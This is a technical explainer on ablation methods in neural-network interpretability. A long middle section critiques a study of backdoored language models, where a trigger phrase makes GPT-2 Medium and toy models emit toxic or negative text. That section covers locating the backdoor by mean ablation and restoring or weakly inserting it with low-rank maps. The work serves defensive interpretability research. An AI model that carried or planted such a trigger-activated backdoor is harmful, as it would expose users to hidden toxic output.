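If removing the top 20 principal components does damage, that might be because the model uses those directions in particular or because removing any 20 directions would do damage. Collins and colleagues made an early comparison in an appendix to their 2018 study of memorisation. They removed the top directions from the activations of image and audio classifiers and compared this with setting randomly chosen units to zero.

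Networks trained on correct labels withstood the removal of random units better than networks that had memorised random labels, but they were more vulnerable to the removal of the top principal directions. Collins and colleagues took this as evidence against the earlier claim in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* that networks which generalise well depend less on single directions.

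The comparison doesn't show whether the network is more sensitive to the top directions than to others. Those directions hold more variance than any other set of the same size, so removing them would do more damage even if the network were equally sensitive to every direction. The two edits also differ because a single unit is one coordinate of the activation, while a principal direction usually mixes many. Passing on only the remainder probably also removed most of the mean, which is large for units that can't output negative numbers.

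A better control removes randomly oriented subspaces of the same dimension. On average, k random directions out of d hold a fraction k/d of the total variance, so 20 directions out of 768 hold about 2.6 percent. If the top 20 hold 60 percent, they hold 23 times as much. Under the quadratic formula, if the model were equally sensitive to all directions, we would expect removing the top 20 to do 23 times as much damage as removing a random 20. If it did only ten times as much, that would suggest the model is less sensitive to the top 20 than to other directions.

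This correction reverses the comparison in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 results. Setting the first component to a single mean did about 90 times as much damage as doing the same to a random direction. But the first component also held over 700 times as much variance as an average direction, so it did only about an eighth as much damage per unit of variance. That lower figure shouldn't be taken as a measurement of sensitivity, because an edit this large may be outside the range of the quadratic formula, but the raw ratio of 90 is even less suitable.

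To avoid relying on the formula, we can make both edits the same size. No other 20 directions hold as much variance as the top 20, so we must either remove more random directions or remove the top ones only in part. We would need to remove about 460 random directions to reach 60 percent of the variance, which would disturb nearly everything. Alternatively, we can shrink the deviation along the top 20 by 21 percent. The average squared change is then 0.21² × 60 percent, or 2.6 percent of the total variance, the same as for removing 20 random directions.

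The two controls answer different questions:

- Random subspaces of the same dimension show whether principal components are a better choice than arbitrary directions.
- Random subspaces of matched variance show whether the model is more sensitive to the principal components than to other directions.

In both cases the researcher should draw many subspaces and report the spread of the results, because a single draw may overlap with an important direction by chance. If the activations have an outlier direction, nearly every random subspace will include a little of it. Drawing the random directions at right angles to the outlier avoids this.

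### Choosing k from the damage

A common way to choose k is to keep enough components for 90 or 95 percent of the variance. In the three-number example, the 90 percent rule gives k = 1, which preserves none of the information the model uses. We should instead choose k from the ablation gap:

1. Find the mean and the principal components on one set of texts.
2. On a second set, measure the gap for k = 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to d. The gap at k = d must be zero, which is a useful check on the code.
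3. Choose the smallest k for which this gap and all those at larger k are below a limit set in advance, allowing for sampling error.
4. Measure the gap at that k again on a third set of texts, because choosing the best-looking point on a noisy curve favours lucky ones.

Plotting the gap for k random directions on the same graph shows how much the ranking by variance helps.

Stopping where the curve first goes flat can leave out directions the model needs. In our example the damage for k = 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 4, 4, 0 and 0, so this rule would choose k = 0. The hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network similarly showed no improvement until the fourth component was included. In a nonlinear network the curve can even rise, if restoring one direction while another is still missing makes later layers compute the wrong result.

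The limit is easier to interpret as a fraction of the damage recovered:

fraction recovered = 1 − gap at k ÷ gap of a full ablation

The choice of full ablation as a baseline can change the answer completely. In the three-number example, zero ablation does damage of 104 and top-1 projection does 4, so keeping x2 seems to recover 96 percent of the damage. Mean ablation also does 4, so against that baseline keeping x2 recovers nothing. All of the apparent recovery comes from restoring the constant x1 = 10. Wang, Ge and colleagues use zero ablation as their baseline, so some of the loss they recover may also come from restoring constants. Mean ablation is the better baseline for choosing how much variation to keep.

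An average over ordinary text can also hide damage on rare or difficult inputs, as the experiment by Friedman and colleagues suggests. If those inputs matter, they need a separate curve.

Researchers can also choose which components to keep by importance instead of variance, estimating each one's importance by removing it separately. In the three-number example, this would keep only x3, so one direction would be enough to avoid damage instead of two. This method takes many more runs. Single removals also miss joint effects like self-repair, so the chosen set still needs testing as a whole on fresh inputs.

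### Directions chosen for their effects

Another option is to account for the model's sensitivity when finding the directions. *The Local Interaction Basis* first finds the principal components and rescales them to equal variance. It then uses gradients to compute how strongly each direction affects the next layer, and rotates again so that the new directions are ordered by that effect. Because of the rescaling, this order reflects both how much a direction varies and how much the next layer responds to it.

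The method helped somewhat in small networks. In five transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, the researchers looked for directions in a middle layer that didn't seem to affect the output. They found about 14 among the principal components and 3 among the new directions. But the method made little difference in GPT-2 small. The researchers could cut 80 to 95 percent of the connections between directions in neighbouring layers before the loss rose by 0.1, and the new directions did only slightly better than principal components. One possible reason is that the method assumes a layer has no more features than dimensions, which may be false for language models.

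*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares principal components with directions trained for a specific purpose. Each test starts with a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity the model computes. For example, when a model adds 17 and 25, it might represent the carried 1. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but replace part of its residual stream with the corresponding part from a run on 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they replaced exactly the part that holds the carried 1, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

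They divided the stream in several ways: into its raw coordinates, its principal components, the features of a sparse autoencoder (a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions out of thousands), and directions trained to make the test succeed. For the first three, they trained a mask to choose which coordinates, components or features to replace. The table gives the percentage of tests with the expected answer, averaged over layers.

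| What the replaced part should hold | Model | Trained directions | Raw coordinates | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | Llama-3.1-8B | 75 | 68 | 62 | 64 | 53 |
| Position of the right answer to a science question | Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 69 | 72 | 55 | 47 |
| Carried 1 in addition | Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |
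| Letter of the right answer to a colour question | Gemma-2-2B | 95 | 84 | 57 | 73 | 61 |

The trained directions generally did best, and principal components were usually no better than raw coordinates. The mask could choose any components, including those with little variance, so the poor results arise because the components themselves often don't separate the quantities in the hypotheses, not because only the top ones were kept.

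The 57 percent on colour questions probably understates how well principal components can work. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the task's roughly 100 examples were too few to find good components. That figure is also an average across layers. In the best layer, principal components scored 96 percent and trained directions 97 percent.

Trained directions have an advantage partly because training rewards any direction that produces the expected answer, whether or not the intact model uses it. In the three-number example, suppose we want to find x2, which the model ignores. If we take the direction halfway between x1 and x2 and replace its value in (10, 3, 1) with its value in (10, −3, 1), we get (7, 0, 1), and the output falls from 12 to 9. This makes it look as though the model uses x2, but the output fell only because the swap carried part of the difference in x2 over into x1, which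 never varies in the intact model. Replacing only x2, which is a principal component, leaves the output at 12, as it should. A high score for a trained direction is therefore good evidence that the direction can control the answer, but weaker evidence that the intact model uses it.

### Why a principal component need not be a concept

Even when the top principal components are the ones the model uses, each may combine several features. Suppose an activation represents two unrelated features, A and B, each on half the time. The activation moves by 1 along some direction when A is on and by 1 the opposite way when A is off. B does the same along a direction at 60° to A's. The first principal component then lies halfway between the two directions, with a variance of 1 + cos 60° = 1.5, and the second has a variance of 0.5.

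The first component therefore measures how many of the two features are on, and the second measures the difference between them. Neither corresponds to A or B. Projecting onto the first keeps 75 percent of the variance but maps inputs with only A and inputs with only B to the same point. A model that needs to tell these inputs apart would fail, and a researcher who tried to name the component would look for a single concept even though it combines two.

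*The Local Interaction Basis* found something like this in small networks trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Given a random animal and a random vehicle, one network's output ranks them correctly 94.6 percent of the time. A single direction that the paper's new method found in the final layer does so 93.2 percent of the time. The distinction between animals and vehicles was spread over several principal components.

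To check that the network uses this direction to separate animals from vehicles, the researchers set each image's value along it to the average for the correct group. Accuracy at naming the object rose from 47.6 to 54.6 percent. Some improvement was expected because the edit gives the network part of the answer, but the edit wouldn't have helped if the direction did something else. However, the animal–vehicle label explained only 54 percent of the variance along this direction.

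A component that does seem to match a concept can mislead in another way. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, a plot of the first two components shows two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The network also computes the hard feature perfectly, but nothing in the plot shows this.

Researchers often try to interpret a direction in a language model by looking at the tokens with the most extreme values along it. For one of the new directions in GPT-2 small, most of the tokens at one end were the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, and most of those at the other end were "cos" or something similar. Neither pattern explained the tokens in between, which make up most of the text. The researchers found the principal components about as hard to interpret as the new directions.

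## Replacing a whole module with a low-rank map

Researchers can use mean ablation to find the module responsible for a behaviour, then replace that module with a much simpler one built from principal components and check whether the behaviour returns. Lamparth and Reuel (2023) did this in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* with models that behave normally until their input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. In this study, the trigger makes the model produce toxic text. A module here is either a layer's MLP or all of its attention heads together. Lamparth and Reuel call their replacement PCP ablation, for "principal component projection".

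### The models and their scores

The study used two sizes of model. The toy models have 338,000 parameters, three layers and a 64-dimensional residual stream. They produce strings of words without grammar. Each word is positive or negative, or neutral in one version, and the model learns to follow a word with more of the same kind. One positive word is the trigger, which should make the model switch to negative words.

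Lamparth and Reuel scored the toy models by negativity, the share of the ten highest-scoring next words that are negative. They used 50 two-word inputs for each combination of word types. When the trigger follows a positive word, negativity is 0.35 in the two-sentiment version and 0.23 in the three-sentiment version, compared with 1.00 after two negative words. The switch is therefore weak even in the intact models.

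The large model is GPT-2 Medium, with 355 million parameters and 24 layers, fine-tuned to produce toxic text after a three-word phrase. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the model's continuation is toxic. Trigger success is the average of this probability over inputs that contain the phrase. In the intact model, trigger success is 0.29, and the average over inputs without the phrase is 0.03.

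### Locating the backdoor with mean ablation

To find the backdoor, Lamparth and Reuel averaged each module's output over test inputs without the trigger, including both benign and toxic ones. They then wrote this average into the model while it processed inputs with the trigger. In the toy models, negativity changed as follows:

| Module replaced by its mean | Two sentiments | Three sentiments |
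|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| Attention, layer 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Attention, layer 2 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Attention, layer 3 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| MLP, any one layer | 0.00 | 0.00 |

They conclude that the backdoor needs every MLP. They don't interpret the zeros for the first attention module the same way, because ablating it made the output incoherent. They accept that the attention heads are also required, but found that a model can acquire the backdoor without any change to its heads.

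These scores come only from inputs with the trigger, so a zero could mean that the model stopped responding to the trigger or that it stopped producing negative words after any input. Running the ablated model on two negative words would distinguish these cases. If negativity stayed near 1.00, the ablation would have removed something specific to the trigger.

The contrast between MLPs and attention also depends on the reference distribution. In a test they call causal patching, Lamparth and Reuel replaced each module's output with its average over pairs of ordinary positive words. This is mean ablation with a narrower set of reference inputs. In the three-sentiment model, it reduced negativity to between 0.00 and 0.03 for every module, including attention. For the attention module in layer 2, negativity was 0.00 with the narrow mean, compared with 0.63 with the broad mean.

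A likely reason is that this module favours positive words. Including negative inputs in the mean weakens that effect, whereas averaging over positive pairs preserves it. Lamparth and Reuel consider the patching result inconclusive and suspect that patching disrupts the model too much. But if they had run only this version, they would have had no grounds for singling out the MLPs.

The logit lens, which converts a module's output directly into scores for the next word and skips all later layers, provided some independent evidence. In the three-sentiment model, the MLP in layer 1 favoured only negative words at the trigger, and 75 percent of the top ten words for the MLP in layer 3 were negative. The MLP in layer 2 favoured only positive words, yet mean-ablating it removed the negativity just as completely. Layer 3 may depend on something in this MLP's output, or replacing that output with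 its mean may disrupt layer 3. The ablation alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Incoherent text looks like a disabled backdoor

For GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel took the means at the ninth token of each input. Ablating modules after layer 8 had little effect. In the first eight layers, trigger success changed from 0.29 to these values:

| Layer | Attention ablated | MLP ablated |
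|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating either module in layer 1 left the model unable to write coherent text, and a classifier that looks for insults will probably find few in gibberish. Any ablation that damages the model's language enough will therefore appear to have disabled the backdoor. This may be why the first MLP seems, on these numbers alone, to be by far the most important part of the backdoor. A forum post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, also argues for a better measure than trigger success for judging ablations of attention heads.

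The remedy is to report how well the model still predicts ordinary text after each ablation. Lamparth and Reuel do this for the MLPs in layers 2 and 3, the pair they chose to study further. Mean-ablating both lowered trigger success to 0.12 but raised validation loss only from 3.25 to 3.34, so incoherence is unlikely to explain the drop in trigger success.

The ablation could still have made the model less toxic in general. Toxicity on inputs without the trigger fell from 0.03 to 0.01, roughly the same proportion as the fall from 0.29 to 0.12, but these figures are too small and too heavily rounded to show whether it did. A better test would check whether the ablation also suppresses toxic text on prompts that elicit it without the trigger.

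### The replacement map

PCP ablation removes the whole module and puts a small linear map in its place. Let h be the vector that the module reads at one token, and f(h) the vector it writes. The procedure is:

1. Run the model on a set of inputs and record f(h). Lamparth and Reuel used their test inputs.
2. Subtract the mean and find the principal components a₁, a₂, … of these outputs, each of length 1.
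3. Choose a small number r of them and replace the module with the map below.
4. Tune the factors σ₁, … σᵣ until the model's behaviour matches the target.

f_PCP(h) = σ₁(a₁·h) a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h) aᵣ

The number r is the map's rank. In GPT-2 Medium, an MLP has about 8.4 million weights, while a rank-2 map consists of two factors and two directions with 1,024 entries each.

The formula for PCP ablation resembles top-k projection, but PCP ablation replaces the module instead of running it and trimming its output. It computes the component of the module's input along each direction and outputs a multiple of that component along the same direction.

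The module's output is added to the residual stream. If we ignore the rescaling of the module's input, a rank-1 map therefore multiplies the stream's value along a₁ by 1 + σ₁ and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. For example, if the value is 2 and σ₁ is 3, the map adds 6 and the new value is 8. A σ₁ of −1 erases the value, and a σ₁ below −1 reverses its sign.

Such a map can strengthen, weaken or reverse a distinction that the stream already contains, but it can't create a new one. Suppose an MLP reads one direction and writes its output along another, where the stream was previously zero. The principal component is the output direction, so a₁·h is zero on every input and the map writes nothing, whatever the factor. When a rank-1 map restores a behaviour, the relevant distinction was probably in the stream before the module acted. This fits Lamparth and Reuel's conclusion that changes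 to the trigger word's starting vector are an important part of the backdoor.

The map also has no constant term. The procedure subtracts the mean to find the directions and never adds it back. Setting every factor to zero therefore gives zero ablation, whereas projecting onto no directions gives mean ablation. In the three-number example, a map that wrote x2 and x3 perfectly would still lose the constant x1, whatever its factors.

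Finally, PCP ablation fits the factors to behaviour. In the toy models, an automatic search chose them to minimise the squared difference between the edited and the original model's negativity scores, so the search selected for the same behaviour that the experiment then reports. Methods for compressing models usually have a different target. *A3* (2025), for example, picks a low-rank form of an MLP that keeps the MLP's own output as close as possible to the original on a sample of text. A particular behaviour may survive that kind of replacement, but the replacement was not selected for preserving it.

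### Restoring the backdoor in the toy models

In the two-sentiment model, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the MLP in layer 1, the MLP in layer 3, or both, with rank-1 maps. The table gives negativity for each type of input, with the validation loss in the last column:

| MLP replaced | Positive, trigger | Positive, positive | Negative, negative | Positive, negative | Negative, positive | Validation loss |
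|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 5.46 |
| Layer 1 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.25 |
| Layer 3 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 5.46 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 6.06 |

Mean ablation of either MLP had taken negativity after the trigger to 0.00, and a map with one adjustable number brought it back to exactly 0.35. The match looks more impressive than it is. When Lamparth and Reuel varied the fitted factor for layer 1, negativity on trigger inputs changed smoothly:

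| Factor, relative to the fitted value | Negativity after the trigger | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.00 | 5.96 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 6.11 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 6.16 |
| 1.00 | 0.35 | 6.25 |
| 1.10 | 0.42 | 6.28 |

Changing the factor can move the remaining score from 0.00 to 0.42, so a search over the factor will find a setting that gives 0.35. The other four scores stayed correct at every setting, which is more informative. The model could still distinguish positive from negative words with its first MLP replaced by a single direction. However, all four scores are close to 0 or 1, where a moderate disturbance may not show.

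The loss is a better test because the search did not use it. For layer 1, the loss rose by 0.79. It was 7.97 before any training, so the replacement reversed nearly a third of the reduction in loss from training. Lamparth and Reuel expected such a simple map to worsen the model somewhat, and report that it still produced coherent words and sequences. But the loss was lower, at 5.96, when the factor was small enough to switch the backdoor off, so the setting that reproduces the backdoor approximates the rest of the model's behavior less well.

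Layer 3 is a much stronger case, because a rank-1 map restored the backdoor there and left the loss at 5.46, even though the tuning did not reward low loss. The loss after mean-ablating the same MLP would be a useful comparison. If it were also close to 5.46, the unchanged loss would be weak evidence about the map, because the MLP would hardly have mattered for ordinary predictions.

The three-sentiment model needed maps of rank 2. Replacing the MLP in layer 1 kept negativity at 0.23 when the trigger followed a positive word and at 0.38 when it followed a neutral one. As a side effect, negativity fell from 1.00 to 0.86 after a positive and then a negative word, and the loss rose from 5.50 to 6.21.

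Lamparth and Reuel then multiplied the two fitted factors by −1.2 and 0.5. Negativity after two negative words dropped to 0.08, while negativity after a positive word and the trigger rose to 0.41. The edited model produced negative words almost only in response to the trigger, which the intact model never did. The edited model's loss was 5.83, lower than that of the replacement fitted to imitate the original. Two factors on two principal components can therefore produce behaviour quite unlike the original model's, so a match with the original after tuning is weaker evidence that the map works the way the MLP did.

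### A partial restoration in GPT-2 Medium

In GPT-2 Medium, Lamparth and Reuel replaced the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together, each with a rank-2 map. They report two settings of the four factors:

| | Intact | Both MLPs mean-ablated | PCP ablation, tuned up | PCP ablation, tuned down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger success | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Toxicity without the trigger | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
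| Validation loss | 3.25 | 3.34 | 3.35 | 3.34 |

The maps recover 0.07 of the 0.17 that mean ablation removed, or about 41 percent, when they are tuned up. The same directions in the same two layers leave less of the backdoor than mean ablation did when they are tuned down. If both results count as support for the claim that the backdoor is in these MLPs, it is hard to see what result other than no effect would count against it.

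The factors couldn't bring trigger success back to 0.29, which suggests that the maps aren't flexible enough to produce whatever result a researcher wants, and that the two MLPs do more than rescale a couple of directions. Lamparth and Reuel say that the technique "only corrects the ASR tendency", where ASR is their abbreviation for trigger success, and that linear maps can't feasibly recover more than two MLPs at once.

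The size of the recovery is also uncertain, because the study reports no sampling errors for these scores. Mean-ablating single modules that the study doesn't single out as important (the attention modules of layers 2 to 8 and the MLPs of layers 5, 7 and 8) gave scores from 0.23 to 0.30. If much of that spread is noise, the rise from 0.12 to 0.19 could be partly noise too. Repeating the evaluation on new prompts would be an easy way to settle this.

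Mean ablation is also the wrong baseline for the map. It writes a constant and PCP ablation doesn't, so moving from one to the other removes the constant as well as adding the map. The right baseline is zero ablation of the two MLPs, which is the same map with every factor set to zero. Lamparth and Reuel don't report the success under zero ablation. If it were already, say, 0.17, the principal components would have contributed almost nothing.

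Lamparth and Reuel also put tuned maps in the same two layers of an ordinary GPT-2 Medium without a backdoor, and toxicity after the phrase rose from 0.00 to 0.03. They present this as inserting a weak backdoor. The small rise suggests that tuned maps can't produce much of the behaviour in a model that never learned it, so at least some of the recovery to 0.19 probably depended on what the backdoored model had learned in fine-tuning.

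### How well the restoration supports the location

Lamparth and Reuel tested whether a tuned map might create the backdoor instead of recovering it. As a control, they replaced the attention module in layer 2 of the three-sentiment model with a rank-4 map, which left the loss almost unchanged at 5.51. They then scaled the map's four factors to see whether these could also control the backdoor. After a positive word and the trigger, negativity was 0.23 in the unedited model, 0.30 with all four factors halved, and 0.26 with the first factor raised by half.

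This is good evidence that the backdoor doesn't respond to every PCP map in the model. But the control was weaker than the edit it was meant to check. In the same model, the dramatic change at the MLP came from reversing the sign of a factor, and the reported settings for the attention module include no reversal. The attention module may also contribute little to the model's output. The map that replaces it treats each token separately, so no information moves between tokens in that layer, yet the loss barely changed. If the module contributes little, turning its factors up or down would have little effect whether or not tuned maps can create a backdoor elsewhere.

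Lamparth and Reuel don't report results for random directions with tuned factors, a comparison that would show whether the principal components matter. In the toy models, geometry favours the principal components over random directions.

In a stream of 64 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/8 with any given direction. A map that reads and writes along a random direction would therefore pick up only a small part of the relevant signal, and its output would be about eight times as large in other directions as along the direction that matters. Random directions would probably do worse, but measuring how much worse requires running the experiment.

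Testing other locations as a control would give more direct evidence of where the backdoor is. Wang and Veitch (2025) show why in their study of truthfulness, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They took a seven-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads and picked the 16 whose activations best distinguished true from false answers. Adding a fixed vector to the output of each of these heads made the model more truthful than doing the same to randomly chosen heads, and the difference was far too large to be chance.

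Wang and Veitch then trained the edits to work as well as possible. Editing the 16 selected heads now worked about as well as fine-tuning for truthfulness without restricting the edit to particular heads, but trained edits to 16 random heads often did just as well. When they edited only one head, five of the 24 they drew at random matched the full fine-tuning, and none of those five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. They conclude that a successful edit gives little or no evidence that the edited place encodes the behaviour.

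The lesson applies less strongly to PCP ablation. Even for one head, Wang and Veitch's edit has over 4,000 adjustable numbers, while Lamparth and Reuel tuned between one and four. Tuning so few is less likely to succeed by accident. The corresponding test would leave the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 mean-ablated and tune a rank-2 map in some later layer. If that also raised trigger success to 0.19, the recovery would not be evidence for the role of the early layers.

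*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether tracing where a model stores a fact predicts where an edit to that fact will succeed. The tracing results explained at most 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success beyond what the choice of layer explained.

Lamparth and Reuel also repeated the fine-tuning of GPT-2 Medium while holding the weights of a single MLP fixed. Trigger success was 0.14 with layer 2 fixed, 0.14 with layer 13, and 0.12 with layer 16 or 22. If the backdoor could only form in the early MLPs, fixing a late one should have made less difference than fixing an early one. They argue that freezing a module changes what fine-tuning can find, so the backdoor may form somewhere else. That is reasonable, but it means that mean ablation locates the backdoor in one trained model, and it might form in different layers in another training run.

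### Later work on triggers

Lamparth and Reuel describe their results as "compelling and empirical, but not necessary and sufficient". They say others need to check whether the findings hold for larger models and for better-made backdoors, which may change behaviour more subtly. They also hoped other interpretability researchers would use PCP ablation, but few, if any, seem to have done so, and later studies of triggers use other tools.

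*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models with 1 to 24 billion parameters in which a trigger switches the output to another language. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, showed that information about the trigger formed between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the layers. Lamparth and Reuel replaced the second and third of 24 MLPs, about 8 to 13 percent of the way through, so both studies found that the model processes the trigger in early layers.

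The studies differ on which modules matter, partly because they examined different ones. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compared the attention heads that respond to the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. Of all the heads in either group, between 18 and 43 percent were in both. A trigger may thus work largely by activating mechanisms the model already has, which would also explain why a map that only amplifies an existing direction can restore part of a backdoor.

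Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, still call the internal mechanisms of backdoors a black box, and they developed a separate causal method to study them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study models with language-switching triggers. Its results better support the idea that parts with similar roles recur in different models than the idea that those parts occupy the same layers or token positions. According to the paper, triggers for harmful instructions or tool use may send information through other positions.

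## How the choice of ablation changes which components look important

Lamparth and Reuel used mean ablation to decide which MLPs to replace with low-rank maps. They might have chosen other modules with a different ablation, because two correct methods can rank the same components differently.

Suppose a model has three components, and its later layers read each one by adding up its coordinates:

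- A outputs a constant 10 on every input.
- B has an average output of zero and varies along one coordinate, with a variance of 9.
- C has an average output of zero and varies along three uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 3, 2 and 1.

If damage is the mean squared change in the sum, ablating each component alone gives:

| Component | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Top-1 projection |
|---|---|---|---|
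| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 3 |

As before, the effect of zero ablation is the squared mean plus the variance, and the effect of mean ablation is only the variance. Top-1 projection keeps all of B's variation but only the largest of C's three variances, so its effect on C is 2 + 1 = 3. A ranks as most important under zero ablation, B under mean ablation and C under top-1 projection.

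Zero ablation ranks components by how much the output would change if each one stopped contributing, which matters to an engineer who wants to delete a component without replacing it. A researcher who wants to know how the model distinguishes one input from another should find mean ablation more suitable, because it ranks components by how much the output depends on their response to the input. Component A doesn't help the model distinguish inputs, because its output never changes.

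The projection ranking measures how much worse the model does when we keep only one direction of a component's variation. This is closer to a measure of complexity than of importance. A and B both score 0, A because its output doesn't vary and B because all of its variation lies along one direction. Reading B's 0 as "unimportant" would mean dismissing the component that matters most under mean ablation. Reporting the mean-ablation and projection results together avoids this mistake, because they show that keeping one direction undoes all of the damage that mean ablation does to B and half of the damage it does to C.

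The projection ranking also depends on k. With k = 2, C's damage falls to 1, and with k = 3 all three components tie at 0. Top-1 removal gives damages of 0, 9 and 3, which puts B first again.

In a real model, using a fixed k could make one type of component look more important than another. The attention output that Wang, Ge and colleagues studied needed far fewer directions than the MLP output, so projecting both onto the same number of directions would probably damage the MLP more, even if mean ablation damaged both equally. To measure this effect, a researcher could rank every head and MLP layer by mean ablation and by projection at several values of k, using the same texts throughout. The experiments below don't measure it, because they compare constants with activations from other inputs.

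### Rankings in GPT-2 small

Li and Janson applied six ablation methods to each of the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. One of them, counterfactual ablation, replaces a component's activation with its activation on the same sentence with different names. Li and Janson think this may be the best of the earlier methods for estimating the harm from deleting a component, when suitable sentences exist, because the replacement conflicts relatively little with the rest of the residual stream.

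| Replacement | Average gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean over task prompts | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled activation | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactual prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual activation | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |

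The rank correlation is 1 if two methods put the components in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For A, B and C, the rank correlation between zero and mean ablation is −0.5.

For the median component, spoofing (the amount by which a gap exceeds the optimal-ablation gap) accounts for about two thirds of the mean-ablation gap and nearly nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap.

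Spoofing seems to be worse for the components with the largest gaps. The average optimal gap is 9 percent of the average mean-ablation gap, compared with 33 percent for the median component. Large gaps count for more in an average, so they must shrink by a larger fraction than the median component's gap when the optimal constant replaces the mean. The components at the top of a mean-ablation ranking therefore tend to have the most inflated scores, although their order may still be right.

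Both kinds of mean ablation and resample ablation agree with counterfactual ablation about equally well, while zero ablation agrees much less. The similar results for mean and resample ablation fit the linear case, in which resampling doubles every component's damage and leaves the order of the components unchanged.

Counterfactual ablation is not a ground truth either. It preserves the information about grammar that zero ablation removes, so the two methods may disagree partly because they measure different things. It also writes false names into the residual stream, so it too can spoof later components. The correlations are good evidence that zero ablation is a poor way to find the components that carry names in this task, but weaker evidence that it is wrong about what the model depends on.

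### Swapping activations and zeroing them

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, use the disagreement between two ablations as a measurement in its own right. They treat each layer's attention heads as one component, which gives GPT-2 small 24 components. On each prompt they record Y, the raw score of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. They then replace one component's output at the last token, either with zeros or with its output on a similar prompt, and compute

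sensitivity = average of (Y − Y after the edit)² ÷ (2 × variance of Y)

Their contrast is the sensitivity to swapping a component's output minus the sensitivity to zeroing it. If the contrast is positive, the wrong content does more harm than no content, and they conclude that the component carries content the task needs. If it is negative, they conclude that later computation depends more on the component writing something than on what it writes.

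On prompts that ask for facts, the first MLP ranked first of the 24 components in sensitivity to swapping but ninth in sensitivity to zeroing. Its sensitivity to swapping was 2.31 times its sensitivity to zeroing. For example, GPT-2 small correctly completes "Yahoo! Tech is owned by" with "Yahoo". When Guo and colleagues replaced the first MLP's output with its output from "Cologne Carnival can be found in", "Yahoo" fell from first to 95th among the model's predictions.

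We would expect a ratio of up to 2 even if false content did no special harm. In a linear model, if a component's contribution to Y has mean m and variance v, a random swap does damage of 2v and zeroing does m² + v, so the difference is

2v − (m² + v) = v − m²

For A, B and C, this is −100, 9 and 6. The contrast is therefore positive whenever the variance of a component's contribution exceeds its squared mean, and the ratio can't exceed 2.

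The measured 2.31 is slightly above that limit. Guo and colleagues also paired each prompt with one that had a similar score, which would usually reduce the damage from a swap. Later layers therefore probably respond badly to the false content, but the excess over 2 is much less striking than the ratio itself. Comparing swapping with mean ablation would be a cleaner test, because m affects neither and any ratio above 2 would point to nonlinear harm.

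Another experiment controlled what the two prompts had in common. Each prompt has a subject, such as a company, and a relation, such as being owned by someone. The table gives the sensitivity to swapping when the second prompt shared the subject, the relation or neither, with 141 pairs for each case. Layer numbers start at zero.

| Component | Both differ | Same subject | Same relation |
|---|---|---|---|
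| First MLP (layer 0) | 0.214 | 0.172 | 0.081 |
| Attention, layer 9 | 0.067 | 0.014 | little changed |

The first MLP's output therefore seems to depend mainly on the relation, and layer 9's attention mainly on the subject. A simpler explanation for the first MLP may be that the swap does harm by making the model process the wrong last word. This early in the model, the residual stream at the last token mostly represents that token, and prompts with the same relation often end in the same word, such as "by" or "in". Testing pairs that share a relation but end in different words would help distinguish these explanations.

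### When zeros and means agree

Li and Subramani got nearly the same results from zero ablation and mean ablation. They studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five language models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored the components with an attribution method, which quickly estimates each component's effect from gradients, and kept the top tenth. A task's circuit was the set of components kept for at least half of the examples.

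Ablating each task's circuit and measuring accuracy on every task gave 6 × 6 × 5 = 180 accuracy drops. For circuits made of heads and MLP layers, the drops from zero ablation and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits made of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the attribution method.

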